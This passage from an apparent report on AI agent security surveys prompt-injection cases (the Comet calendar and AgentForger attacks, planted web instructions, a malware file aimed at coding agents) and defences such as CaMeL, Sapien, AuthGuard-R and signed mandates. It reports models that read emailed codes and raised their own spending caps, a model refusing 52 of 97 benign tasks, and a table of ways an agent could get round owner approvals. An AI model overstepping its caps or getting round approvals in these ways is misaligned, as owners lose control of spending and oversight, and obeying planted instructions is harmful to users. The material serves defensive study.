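Zenity Labs compares the attack to cross-site request forgery, an old trick in which a malicious page makes the victim's browser send a request to a site where the victim is logged in. The browser is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Websites usually defend against this by putting a random value in their own pages and rejecting any request that doesn't include it. This defense probably would not have helped here, since OpenAI's own page submitted the instructions. A safer page would have placed them in the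 text box and waited for the employee to press "send", although some employees would have pressed it without reading the instructions.

Comet's model had to tell its user's wishes from a stranger's. In AgentForger, ordinary web code presented the stranger's words as the employee's before they reached the model, so even a model that never confused data with instructions would have obeyed them. Because the flaw was in that code, OpenAI could fix it in four days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a comparable weakness in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant did not check whether a click came from a person, so another browser extension could fake a click and make the assistant read the user's email and documents.

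Removing the instructions from the link blocked one route for harmful text, but text arriving by another route could still lead the builder to switch off approvals. Approvals are dependable only if a person has to change them on a separate settings page that the agent can't operate.

### How this differs from a stolen password

A thief with a stolen password usually logs in from an unfamiliar device, often in another country. The service can detect this and ask for a code from the owner's phone. Comet and the forged agent gave the services no such warning sign, because the victim had already passed any two-factor check and every session and token was genuine. Encryption didn't help either, because it protected the stolen data all the way to the attacker's server, as it had protected the floor plans that DJI sent to Azdoufal.

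A log of the vault attack would show that the user's browser opened the calendar, signed in to 1Password, displayed an entry and loaded a web page, all of which the user was allowed to do. Zenity says many of the actions in the file attack would also look legitimate in logs. The sequence is odd, but an investigator could explain it only if the log also recorded that Comet had just read a stranger's invitation and what it said.

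In the AgentForger case, an employer who looked only at the account history would conclude that the employee had built the agent and told it to collect salary data, and the employee might have trouble proving otherwise.

Recovery is different too. Someone whose password has leaked can change it and log out every device, but a new password doesn't remove a malicious invitation from the calendar. It also may not stop an agent that an attacker has already published, so somebody has to find that agent and delete it.

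A login can't reveal this kind of hijacking, so security specialists look at what an agent could do if misled. Simon Willison, a software developer and researcher, warns of a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak data after reading a single malicious text. Comet had all three, because it could send information out just by loading an ordinary web page. Help Net Security describes a related rule from Meta that lets an agent have any two of these abilities without human approval but requires a person to be involved if it has all three.

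Meta's rule is easy to apply to an agent that only summarises public web pages, but a calendar assistant has to read private appointments and strangers' invitations and then send replies, so it would need a person's approval. Zenity Labs warns that people who see too many such requests start approving them by reflex. Finer permission checks outside the model can reduce the number of requests. Willison's list deals only with data theft, and an agent that cannot send anything out can still delete its owner's files.

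### Instructions planted on public websites

Researchers carried out the Comet and AgentForger attacks as demonstrations. To find out whether anyone was attempting such attacks in practice, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. It looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, used its Gemini model to classify the text by purpose, and had people review the results. The early searches mostly turned up articles and research papers about prompt injection.

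Much of what remained was fairly harmless. Some site owners wanted AI assistants to change their tone as a joke, or to add useful context to a summary. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business or leave the site alone. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data, and several pages with commands to delete the files of anyone whose assistant ran them. It thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work, and most seemed to be pranks or experiments by individual site owners.

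The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the page counts, so how many pages that represents is unknown. In results published in April 2026, Google expected the number and sophistication of attacks to rise because agents have become more capable and so more valuable to hijack.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 collection and added results from two services that scan internet-connected machines. They confirmed about 15,400 injected instructions. Roughly one in 124,000 of the Common Crawl pages contained at least one.

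More than half of the instructions told an AI visitor to produce rubbish, such as strings of random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to expose visiting bots, for example by asking any AI to include a certain word in its reply. Some instructions had more than one purpose. Only 13 were meant to obtain confidential information, and nine of those were aimed only at the developer's standing instructions. A site owner who plants a trap for bots that copy the site is arguably defending property, so the total is a poor measure of crime.

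Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 tests in which 13 models read such pages. The models followed the embedded instructions in at most 8% of tests, and this highest rate came from smaller models reading the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, which shows, for example, that a sentence is in a hidden comment, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

A low rate is less comforting when attempts cost almost nothing. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 assistants would succeed at least once with probability

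1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The tests also used wording taken from people's websites, most of it crude and copied from a few templates. Zenity Labs studied Comet closely and wrote its instructions specifically for that product, so a rate measured on generic text may greatly underestimate the rate for such an attack.

Both surveys cover only public web pages, so they would miss attacks sent by email or calendar invitation, which no public archive collects. An attacker who wants one person's password vault would more likely use one of those. The surveys' keyword searches would also miss attacks with unusual wording.

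### Attempts and confirmed damage

Some attempts look plainly criminal. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments, though this doesn't show that any agent paid. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

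The security firm Forever Security found a file of planted instructions on a customer's computer. The file was disguised as engineering notes and told a coding agent to install malware and send out login tokens. The firm says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. It could only guess that the file had come from a compromised website. In later tests, it got both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code to follow the instructions. The account comes from the firm that sold the protection, but unlike the Comet and AgentForger cases, it describes a real attacker and a real machine.

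The broadest review is OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. Its 2025 edition described plausible threats, while the 2026 edition cites published software flaws, vendors' warnings and breach reports for nearly every type of risk. The report links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in OWASP's list for agents. This shows how many kinds of failure can result from injection, but not what share of incidents it causes. Help Net Security's headline, which attributes most failures "in production" to injection, therefore goes further than this evidence supports.

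The most concrete damage in Help Net Security's account came from malicious software packages. In March 2026 attackers used a stolen publishing token to release two altered versions of LiteLLM, a package that many agent programs use to connect to language models. The malicious code was available for three hours, during which people or automated systems downloaded it nearly 47,000 times. In another case, the makers of an email tool for agents released fifteen clean versions before adding a line that leaked data. Neither attack depended on a model treating a stranger's text as an instruction, because the victims had installed the attacker's code themselves. Signatures alone wouldn't have helped much, since in both cases the code came through the package's normal channel.

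Prompt injection remains first on OWASP's separate 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, which OWASP says draws on thousands of real incidents. The ranking combines frequency with potential severity, so it doesn't show that injection is the most frequent cause of harm, or how that harm compares with the harm from agents that overstep unprompted.

In Menlo's 2026 consumer survey, quoted in TechRadar's Manus report, 36% had given agents access to their email, 27% to their calendar and 20% to financial accounts. An attacker who knows someone's address can put text in their inbox or calendar without their permission by sending an email or an invitation.

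## Permission checks outside the model: CaMeL and AuthGuard-R

Anyone who knows an assistant's address can send it text, so the owner should expect some of that text to mislead the assistant eventually. The defences in this section therefore let the model propose any action, but an ordinary program between the model and its tools decides which actions to carry out. The program can contain mistakes, but persuasive text can't make it ignore its rules. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that defences that rely on the model's own judgement, such as prompt warnings and extra training, have performed poorly against attackers who adapt to them.

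The rule of least privilege is harder to apply to an assistant than to a compiler, because an assistant's task changes with every request. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, gives the example of a tool that sends money. An assistant needs the tool when its owner says "refund the person who sent me money last week", but not when the owner wants a summary of the inbox. A permanent list of permissions either blocks the refund or leaves the tool available during the summary, when a malicious email could trigger a theft. The permissions therefore have to change with the request, and the program that enforces them often also has to know where a name or an amount came from.

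### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, does both. Debenedetti and colleagues published it in 2025 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an assistant's work between two language models.

The planning model receives the owner's request and a description of the available tools, but no emails, documents or web pages. It writes a short program that sets out every step of the task. The reading model handles the untrusted material and has no tools, so it can only fill in blanks in the plan. A third component, the interpreter, is ordinary software that runs the plan and calls the tools.

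Suppose the owner says: "Send Bob the file he asked for. His address and the file's name are in my notes from Monday's meeting." The planning model might write:

```
notes   = open_note("Monday meeting")
address = read("Bob's email address", notes)
name    = read("the file Bob asked for", notes)
file    = open_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

One of the people who can edit the notes has added a line telling any AI assistant to email this month's invoices to a stranger. An ordinary agent would read that line and might obey it. In CaMeL, the planning model finished the program before anything opened the notes, and the program has no step for sending invoices. The line might still mislead the reading model, but that model can only return text, and the interpreter expects an email address. An invitation got Comet to open a password vault, but a CaMeL plan for accepting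 a meeting would likewise have no step for that.

A less obvious attack changes the data but not the plan. The poisoned line might say that Bob has a new address and give the attacker's. The reading model then extracts that address as instructed and returns it as Bob's. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of CaMeL, that separating the two models may not stop this kind of attack.

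CaMeL's answer is to track the origin of data. The interpreter attaches a tag to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it, and anything computed from that value keeps the tag. In the example, the address carries a tag showing that it came from notes other people can edit. The file's tag lists the owner and Bob's real address as permitted readers. Before each action the interpreter runs a rule, which for email might be:

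allow if the owner's request gave the recipient's address, or the recipient may already read the attachment

The attacker's address meets neither condition, so the interpreter refuses to send the email.

If the poisoned line names the wrong file, but one that the real Bob may read, this rule lets the email go out because it can't check which file Bob asked for. If the owner hasn't yet shared the right file with Bob, the rule also blocks a legitimate request until someone approves it.

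CaMeL's designers call the tags capabilities, but they differ somewhat from Hardy's capabilities, which give a program the right to use a particular file. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical analysis of such designs, CaMeL's tags describe how a value relates to other data and to the steps of the plan, and a separate rule determines what may happen to the value.

The tracking also has gaps. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, discuss a flaw that *The LLMbda Calculus* identified in CaMeL's interpreter. For example, a plan might set "approved" to yes and change it to no only if a document contains the word "cancelled". An attacker who deletes that word keeps the value at yes, yet the interpreter may still label it as trusted, because the line that would have linked it to the document never ran. An attacker can also use the document to choose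 between two routes in the plan. This adds no new actions, but it may lead to one that the owner didn't want in this case.

### The AgentDojo test and CaMeL's scores

Researchers usually test such defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated workplaces that Debenedetti also led. It gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks in office work, team chat, banking and travel. It also hides an attacker's instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email, and checks whether the agent carries it out. The original version combined tasks and attacks into 629 test cases, and later versions have 949.

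Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

| | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Tasks completed during an attack | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 57.7% | 0.0% |

The researchers ran the undefended agent but took CaMeL's scores from its designers' published results, which they couldn't fully reproduce, so the columns are only roughly comparable. CaMeL stopped every attack, but it completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent when there were no attacks. Under attack, it did slightly better than the undefended agent because the attacks hardly affected its work.

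*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, reports a worse result for usefulness from running CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo through an adapter. CaMeL again stopped all 629 attacks, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. That figure is probably pessimistic, because people testing a rival's software have less reason to tune it well. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, which is hard to reconcile with either set of scores.

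The zero in the security row is also weaker evidence than it looks. The AgentDojo paper calls its attacks relatively simple. Bhagwatkar and colleagues matched CaMeL's zero by having a second language model delete suspicious text from whatever the agent read, and that agent completed 74% of the tasks. They conclude that the test is too easy. The argument for CaMeL therefore depends more on its design than on its score. A cleverly worded attack could get past a filter like theirs, whereas CaMeL's planning model never sees the attacker's words.

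Many of the lost tasks fail because CaMeL fixes its plan before the agent sees any results, so it can't add a step when a result shows that one is needed. If Bob's file turns out to be a shortcut to another file, an ordinary agent opens the second file, but CaMeL can do so only if the planning model anticipated the shortcut. The planning model must also know the format of each tool's output in advance. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) adds that CaMeL's plans must be written in a reduced version of Python that doesn't let them define their own functions.

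Stronger models seem to plan around these limits better. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks carried out by teams of agents. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

CaMeL also needs more computation. Debenedetti and colleagues report that it multiplies the models' input text by about 2.8 and their output text by about 2.7. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Running 17 tasks, with up to five attempts at each, cost $5.40 in model fees. The planning model accounted for most of that because it had to write long plans covering everything the screen might show. Adding a check on the structure of the screen's contents raised the total to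 $11.57.

### When one agent instructs another

Companies increasingly build systems in which one agent assigns work to several specialised agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system.

In one test, a team of three agents was asked to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent summarised the records without obeying the instruction, then put the summary in a message asking a third agent to send it. The third agent treated the whole message, including the attacker's instruction, as its user's request, so its planning model added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

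The origin tags had disappeared when the text passed from one agent to the next. The fix gives each agent two separate inputs, one for instructions and one for data that is hidden from the planning model. An interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions. Across five models, each tested on 949 attack cases, attacks on the undefended team succeeded 12.9% of the time on average. Separate CaMeL protection for each agent cut that to 0.2%, and the two-input version stopped every attack. CaMeL's own permission rules were switched off in these tests, so the results reflect only the separation of plans from data.

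### A robot that carries the right package to the wrong room

CaMeL was designed for software that handles email and files. In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) apply a similar check to robots directed by a language model. They point out that most robot defences test whether an action is physically safe, which doesn't show whether the owner allowed it.

The paper's example is a hospital robot that has to take a medicine package from a pharmacy desk to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, its camera reads a printed notice saying that Station 101 has closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The language model treats the notice as an update and plans a new route. The robot would hit nobody and break no speed limit on that route, so a safety check would allow it, and the medicine would go to the wrong place.

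A robot can move safely while doing something its owner has not authorised. Its surroundings and movements determine whether it is safe, but they don't show what the owner chose to allow. Filming a public corridor and filming a private office may involve the same harmless camera movement, but the owner may have allowed only one of them. The home robot that opens the front door at eleven at night also moves safely, whether or not the owner allowed it.

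AuthGuard-R compares each proposed action with a mission that the operator has confirmed and digitally signed. The mission names the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, any numerical limits and an expiry time. A separate program checks physical safety, and the robot moves only if both programs agree:

execute = the mission allows it AND it is physically safe

AuthGuard-R also tracks where each detail of an action came from, and the source limits what that detail can change. The planner can use text from the camera to determine that a door is closed, but only the operator or an authorised supervisor can change the destination. If Station 101 really has closed, the operator has to sign a new mission, so the notice can still delay the medicine but can't redirect it. For emergencies, Chepuri and Srivastava suggest a small set of actions that need no new approval, such as stopping.

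### Eleven attacks and seven legitimate actions

Chepuri and Srivastava tested AuthGuard-R on eleven unauthorised actions and seven legitimate ones that they wrote by hand. The unauthorised actions included changing the destination, taking the wrong object and reusing an old mission. The safety check alone allowed all eleven. With AuthGuard-R added, the system blocked all eleven and still allowed the seven legitimate actions.

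The first result was certain in advance, because every attack was designed to pass the safety check. It shows that some actions are safe but unauthorised, as the hospital example did, but not how often a real safety check would miss an attack.

The second result is weak evidence of reliability. Even if the eleven attacks were a random sample of real ones, a gate that missed 24% of attacks would have about a 1 in 20 chance of blocking them all. A gate that wrongly refused 35% of legitimate requests would have about the same chance of accepting all seven. The attacks weren't a random sample, since the people who wrote the rules also wrote the attacks. The paper's breakdown of the attacks by type also adds up to ten, not eleven.

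A larger experiment had two language models plan actions and fed them false notices and other misleading text. In 240 trials, the models proposed 109 actions that violated the mission, 23 from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 86 from Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. This difference is a good reason not to rely on a model's own caution. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 actions, but that result is less informative because the experiment defined a violation as a change to something the mission protected, and AuthGuard-R checks for the same thing. The experiment did not test any actions on a real or simulated robot.

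In an early trial, the robot was supposed to return to its base only when its battery was low, but nobody had written that condition into the mission. AuthGuard-R therefore accepted an unwarranted return. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, the program rejected the same action.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

For some tasks, whether an action is acceptable depends on what the agent has already done. In the refund example, a list of permitted tools would let the agent read past transactions and send money, so an attacker who took over the agent could send any amount to anyone. Sapien can require the agent to read the transactions first, and then let it pay only someone who sent money in the past week, and only the amount they sent.

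Sapien has a language model write these rules for each request. This model receives only the owner's request and the tools' documentation, much like CaMeL's planning model, to keep an attacker from influencing the rules. Ordinary code then checks every action the agent proposes. The agent still chooses its next step, so it can react to what it finds. If the code refuses an action, the agent gets an explanation and can try another.

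When code can't check a condition, such as whether an email fairly summarizes a document, a rule can use a language model's yes-or-no answer. An attacker might fool that model, but a wrong answer can't extend the agent's permissions, because the code still enforces the other rules.

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, then checking whether the rules left any sequence of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal. Depending on the model, Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83% to 87% for a simple list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks in more realistic software, it ruled out 65% of 212 attacks, while the list ruled out 32%. These figures can't be compared with CaMeL's zero, because CaMeL's score measures how often planted text worked, and many planted texts fail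 even against an undefended agent.

CaMeL applies each rule to a single action when the agent tries it. Nikolaou and colleagues extend this with CaMeLoT, which checks a whole plan before it starts. In their example, a company's security staff must approve any disconnection of a computer from the network. CaMeLoT searches the plan for any route that reaches the disconnection without approval, and sends that route back to the planning model to fix. It can also check that every plan that opens an incident report eventually closes it. Sapien can't do that, because it can stop a forbidden action but can't make an agent finish its work.

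All these checks apply to the proposed action, whatever prompted it. If an agent misreads its instructions and tries to pay the wrong person, Sapien's rules can stop the payment even though no attacker is involved.

### Who writes the rules?

Someone has to turn the owner's wishes into rules that code can enforce. In CaMeL, programmers write these rules as short functions for each tool. They may be able to do this carefully for a bank's payment agent, but it is a lot of work for an assistant with hundreds of tools. AuthGuard-R can use a language model to draft the mission, which the operator then confirms. The operator has to read the draft properly because, as Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge, the robot will take the package to the wrong destination if the operator confirms it.

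No human reviews the rules that a model writes for Sapien, so Sapien can handle any request, but nobody catches the model's mistakes. In one test, the model wrote a rule requiring an exact match for "London Luxury Hotel", but the booking system listed the hotel as "London Luxury", so the agent couldn't complete a legitimate task. In another, the model misspelled a setting's name, which left the real setting unprotected.

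Even a perfect rule-writer can't make a vague request precise. "Handle my inbox" permits many actions. If the owner asks for a reply to Bob and two people called Bob have written, the rules allow a reply to either. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect the ambiguity and ask the owner before starting.

Owners can also hand over control without realising it. If an owner asks an assistant to do everything on an online to-do list, Sapien waits until the agent has fetched the list, then writes rules for the tasks on it. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore add a task, and Sapien will write rules that permit it. Tiffany and colleagues reply that the owner chose to trust the list. This is reasonable if the owner knows who can edit it, but Ash's "constitution" showed how easily an agent can come to treat a stranger's editable page as standing instructions.

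### Harm within permitted actions

An attacker can sometimes do harm using only permitted actions. In one test of Sapien, the agent had to write a summary of interview feedback, and the attacker wanted it to strongly recommend a candidate who had been rejected. The agent has to write to that file, so blocking the tool isn't an option, and code can't easily tell an honest summary from a false one. Attacks like this, where the harm lies in the meaning of the content, made up 82% of those Sapien failed to rule out on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon.

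CaMeL has the same weakness. A poisoned document can lead its reading model to write a false summary, and the plan will deliver that summary to the right person. Origin tags can show the owner that the text came from an untrusted source, but not whether it is true.

Permission checks also work better when each tool can do only a narrow range of things. It is easy to check a tool that sends a stated amount to a stated person, but a rule for a tool that runs any command would have to predict what an arbitrary program will do. Tiffany and colleagues blocked a general programming tool in their Toolathlon tests for this reason. The OpenClaw agents in "Agents of Chaos" had an unrestricted shell, so a permission check would have achieved little unless their owners had first replaced it with narrower tools.

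### What the owner gives up

Sapien reduces task completion less than CaMeL does. On AgentDojo, it completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks than the same agent without rules. Sapien mainly slows the agent down. An average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 seconds without it, largely because the model had to write the rules first. On Toolathlon's longer tasks, the average rose by about a quarter, from 548 to 679 seconds. On AgentDojo, the agent often couldn't recover after Sapien refused an action, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed.

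Relying on a cautious model also has a drawback, because it can refuse legitimate tasks. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 on their version of AgentDojo with no attack present, it refused 52 of the 97 tasks. They suspect it detected that the setting was a security test. If so, it might refuse less in ordinary use.

Strict permission checks reduce usefulness more when the job is less predictable. A robot that carries packages between known rooms can work under a narrow mission all day, and an unexpected closure requires only one new signature from the operator. A personal assistant handles unexpected requests in almost every inbox, so strict rules will often stop it. The owner can let it ask for approval each time, but may then start approving by reflex again. It is probably better to keep strict checks for payments, deletions and messages to new recipients, and let the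 assistant read and draft freely.

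## Signed mandates: proving that an agent acts for its owner

Permission checks like CaMeL's run on the owner's side, so the shop, bank or email service that receives a request can't see them. The service sees only the login or token that comes with the request. Most agents use their owner's login or token, so the service can't tell whether the owner, the agent or a thief sent the request.

### Borrowed keys

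Coding agents usually pick up whatever credentials they find on the developer's computer, as Ganesan (2026) explains in *Agent Authenticator*. Most of these are bearer secrets, which work for anyone who holds them. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. Of these servers, 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens.

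In 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a software package for developers, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines. They also used AI tools they found on those machines to search for more. A thief can use such a credential from their own computer, and the service will log the activity under the developer's account.

An attacker can also misuse a token without stealing it. Ganesan describes how a malicious message on a public GitHub project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish what it found. The user's single token covered all of those projects, so GitHub allowed every step.

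Services that can't tell these cases apart may shut out honest agents too. *I-HITL*, a paper on human approval of agents' actions (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), reports that some banks have begun to block agents or give them read-only access to accounts.

### Three tokens instead of one

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the agent its own credentials. A service could then check whether it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do.

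The proposal extends two standards that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to another, so that, for example, an online calendar can read flight times from an airline without the airline password. OpenID Connect adds a statement of who the person is, signed by a company called the identity provider. Many "log in with" buttons use it.

The owner logs in to the identity provider, registers the agent there, and signs a permission. The agent ends up with three tokens:

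- The user's ID token is the provider's statement of who the owner is, the same as in an everyday login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- The delegation token, which the owner signs, states what the agent may do and until when. It also contains hashes of the other two tokens.

Because of the hashes, nobody can attach the owner's permission to a different agent.

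An owner could instead paste a card number into the chat and tell the agent to stay within a budget, but the limit would then hold only if the model obeyed it. South and colleagues prefer that a booking service store the card and enforce the limit itself. The agent-ID token can also prevent honest mistakes. In one of their examples, an agent that can read only text logs in to a medical portal as the doctor and receives a patient's video assessment. If the token had stated that the agent could read only text, the portal could have asked a person to watch the video.

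South and colleagues want the binding limits to cover things ordinary software can check, such as folders, accounts and sums of money. A language model can draft these rules from the owner's plain-language request, but the owner has to review them, as the operator does with an AuthGuard-R mission. The paper is a proposal and leaves open how reliably a model would translate such requests into rules.

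### Two hundred euros, one shop, before Friday

Suppose an owner wants an agent to buy a lamp. A mandate built on these tokens might contain:

```
number:      4711
owner:       hash of the owner's ID token
agent:       hash of the agent-ID token
shop:        lamps.example
permission:  buy goods for up to €200 in total
deliver to:  the owner's home address
valid until: midnight at the end of Thursday
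```

The owner reads this on a phone and approves it, and the phone computes

Sign(owner's private key, Hash(mandate))

On Tuesday the agent finds a lamp for €140. The shop sends it a fresh random number *r*, and the agent returns the tokens, the signed mandate and

Sign(agent's private key, Hash(mandate) + "one lamp, €140" + *r*)

The shop then checks the chain:

1. The identity provider has signed both ID tokens, which contain the owner's and the agent's public keys.
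2. The owner's signature on the mandate is valid, and the hashes in the mandate match the two ID tokens.
3. The agent's signature is valid and covers this order and this *r*.
4. The mandate names this shop and this delivery address, and it has neither expired nor been cancelled.
5. The amount already spent plus the price is no more than €200.

The order passes, and the shop records that €60 is left.

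If the agent had chosen a €250 lamp, every signature would still have been valid, but the shop would have refused the order at the fifth check. The agent can't raise the mandate's limit from €200 to €250, because the owner's signature would no longer match. It also can't place two orders for €125, because the first would leave only €75.

The shop has to keep one running total for this to work. Otherwise, two of its servers handling orders at the same moment may both approve spending from the same €200. A mandate for several shops is harder to enforce, because none of them knows what the others have sold. The owner's bank or card company would have to keep the total.

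A thief who copies the mandate can't spend anything without the agent's private key, whereas a thief who copied a card number could use it immediately, and to buy things other than lamps.

On Wednesday the owner finds an old lamp in the attic and cancels the mandate. The phone sends the cancellation to the identity provider, which marks number 4711 as revoked, but the shop learns this only when it asks. If it asks before every order, the cancellation takes effect immediately, but the provider learns of every purchase and an outage at the provider stops sales. If the shop reuses each answer for ten minutes, the agent may have up to ten minutes to spend the last €60. The expiry date limits the damage if the cancellation never arrives. Cancelling doesn't undo Tuesday's purchase, so the owner still has to return that lamp.

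Owners can cancel only the mandates and agents they know about. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, cites an industry group's advice to record every identity given to a program in a central registry and name a person responsible for it. An employer with such a registry would have been more likely to notice the agents that Zenity created in employees' names through a single link.

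### A passkey that an agent can use

Ganesan's November 2026 design addresses where to keep the agent's private key. It borrows from passkeys, which many websites now offer in place of passwords. A passkey is a key pair for one website, often held in secure hardware. The browser controls which site may use it, so a fake bank website gets nothing that works at the real bank. But using a passkey normally requires a fingerprint, a PIN or a touch each time, which an agent working overnight can't supply.

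The Agent Authenticator is a separate program that keeps the agent's keys in a secure chip and signs requests for it. The language model never receives a key. Each agent has a different key for each service, and the program that launched the agent reads the service's address from the live network connection. If a malicious web page sends the agent to a fake lamp shop, the model may mistake it for the real one, but the authenticator has no key for the fake shop's address.

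The owner signs the mandate with an ordinary passkey. Websites normally send a passkey a random number to sign. Ganesan's design sends the mandate's hash instead, so existing passkey hardware can sign it without modification. Every request the agent then makes includes that hash, the action and a counter that must rise each time. If it doesn't, the service treats the key as copied and revokes it.

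A mandate can also require a person's approval for particular actions. If the owner requires approval for orders above €100, the authenticator sends a summary of the €140 order to the owner's phone. The owner's passkey signs the hash of that request, so the approval can't be used to buy a different lamp. If the mandate allows it, the agent may pass part of its job to another agent, but the second agent's permissions can't be broader or expire later than the first's. A company's identity provider can send a signal that makes the authenticator destroy an agent's keys.

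Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three of the five incidents he examined, including the Nx theft, and limited the damage in the other two. He calls these judgments qualitative. He hasn't built the full system or measured anything, and his security analysis is informal.

The Nx verdict also depends on the authenticator refusing requests from malware or any other program it didn't launch. Ganesan considers this check weak on some computers, since most desktop operating systems can't certify which program sent a request. An intruder with administrator rights can defeat the check, but his analysis excludes such intruders.

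### When the agent controls the whole computer

In their October 2026 paper, Breckenridge and colleagues begin with the case that Ganesan leaves out, where the agent has taken over the owner's computer. Everything the owner sends to a service from that computer passes through the agent. They ask whether the service can still tell the owner's approval from the agent's.

They first tested a real product, the agent wallets offered by the cryptocurrency company Circle. The owner can set a spending cap, and raising it requires a one-time code that Circle emails to the owner. The researchers gave an agent a wallet with a daily cap of one cent and access to the owner's email, as personal agents commonly have. They ran three experiments with ten models, 20 times each.

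In the first, the agent had to pay three one-cent invoices, and there was no attacker. Nine of the ten models read the code in the inbox and raised their own cap in at least one run. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 raised the daily cap from one cent to $5 and mentioned this in its final report. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to raise the cap. It paid what the cap allowed and reported the remaining invoices to the user.

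"At least one run" is a low bar. A model that raises the cap only 5% of the time would do so at least once in 20 runs with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The instructions also never mentioned the cap, so the models had to infer that the owner wanted to keep it. The instructions did tell the agent to stop and ask if a request conflicted with the user's constraints. Even if models rarely raise the cap, an owner who relies on it has little reassurance, because a model may respect it for weeks before raising it.

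In the second experiment, an email from an attacker urged the agent to raise the cap. Seven models did so, which was fewer than without the email, partly because some recognised the attack and became more careful. In the third, the agent only had to summarise the inbox, which contained a message from an attacker posing as the owner and asking for two cents. Five models raised the cap and paid. Most of these runs involved Qwen and DeepSeek models, while the GPT and Claude models largely resisted.

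The researchers told Circle on 22 September. Circle now advises customers not to give an agent unrestricted access to the email account that receives the codes, and to type in each code themselves. The advice is sensible, but an agent that finds a logged-in browser session can still get to the inbox.

Breckenridge and colleagues also proved that better code cannot solve the problem if the owner can use only the agent's computer. That computer can run a program that receives what the owner would have seen and replies as an approving owner would. The service gets exactly the same messages as it would from a genuine approval, so if it accepts genuine approvals, it also accepts fake ones. A password chosen and typed on that computer doesn't help, because the agent can read it.

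The owner therefore needs a trusted device that the agent doesn't control, and the paper proves which devices are sufficient. The owner and the device need a link on which the agent either can't read what the device shows or can't fake what the owner enters. The link between the device and the service needs the same kind of protection. The proofs assume that digital signatures can't be forged and that the service is honest.

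Many familiar devices fail one of these conditions:

| Way of approving | How an agent could get round it |
|---|---|
| Code sent by text message or email | Read the message |
| Code from an authenticator app | Copy the app's secret during setup, when the computer displays it |
| Security key without a screen | Describe one action to the owner and have the key sign another |
| Push approval, as in Duo Mobile | Enrol a key of its own, which the service can't distinguish from the phone's |
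| Ledger wallet, using a key derived from the recovery phrase | Only if the owner gives it the phrase |
| Countersign, or a suitable hardware token with its own screen | No way under the paper's assumptions |

Countersign is the researchers' prototype for Android phones and iPhones. The service sends the proposed action to the phone, the app displays it, and the owner approves it with a fingerprint or face scan. The phone's secure hardware then signs the displayed text. Google's or Apple's attestation lets the service confirm that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app. The core code is about 800 lines for the service and 150 for each app, so a bank or shop could probably add something similar fairly easily.

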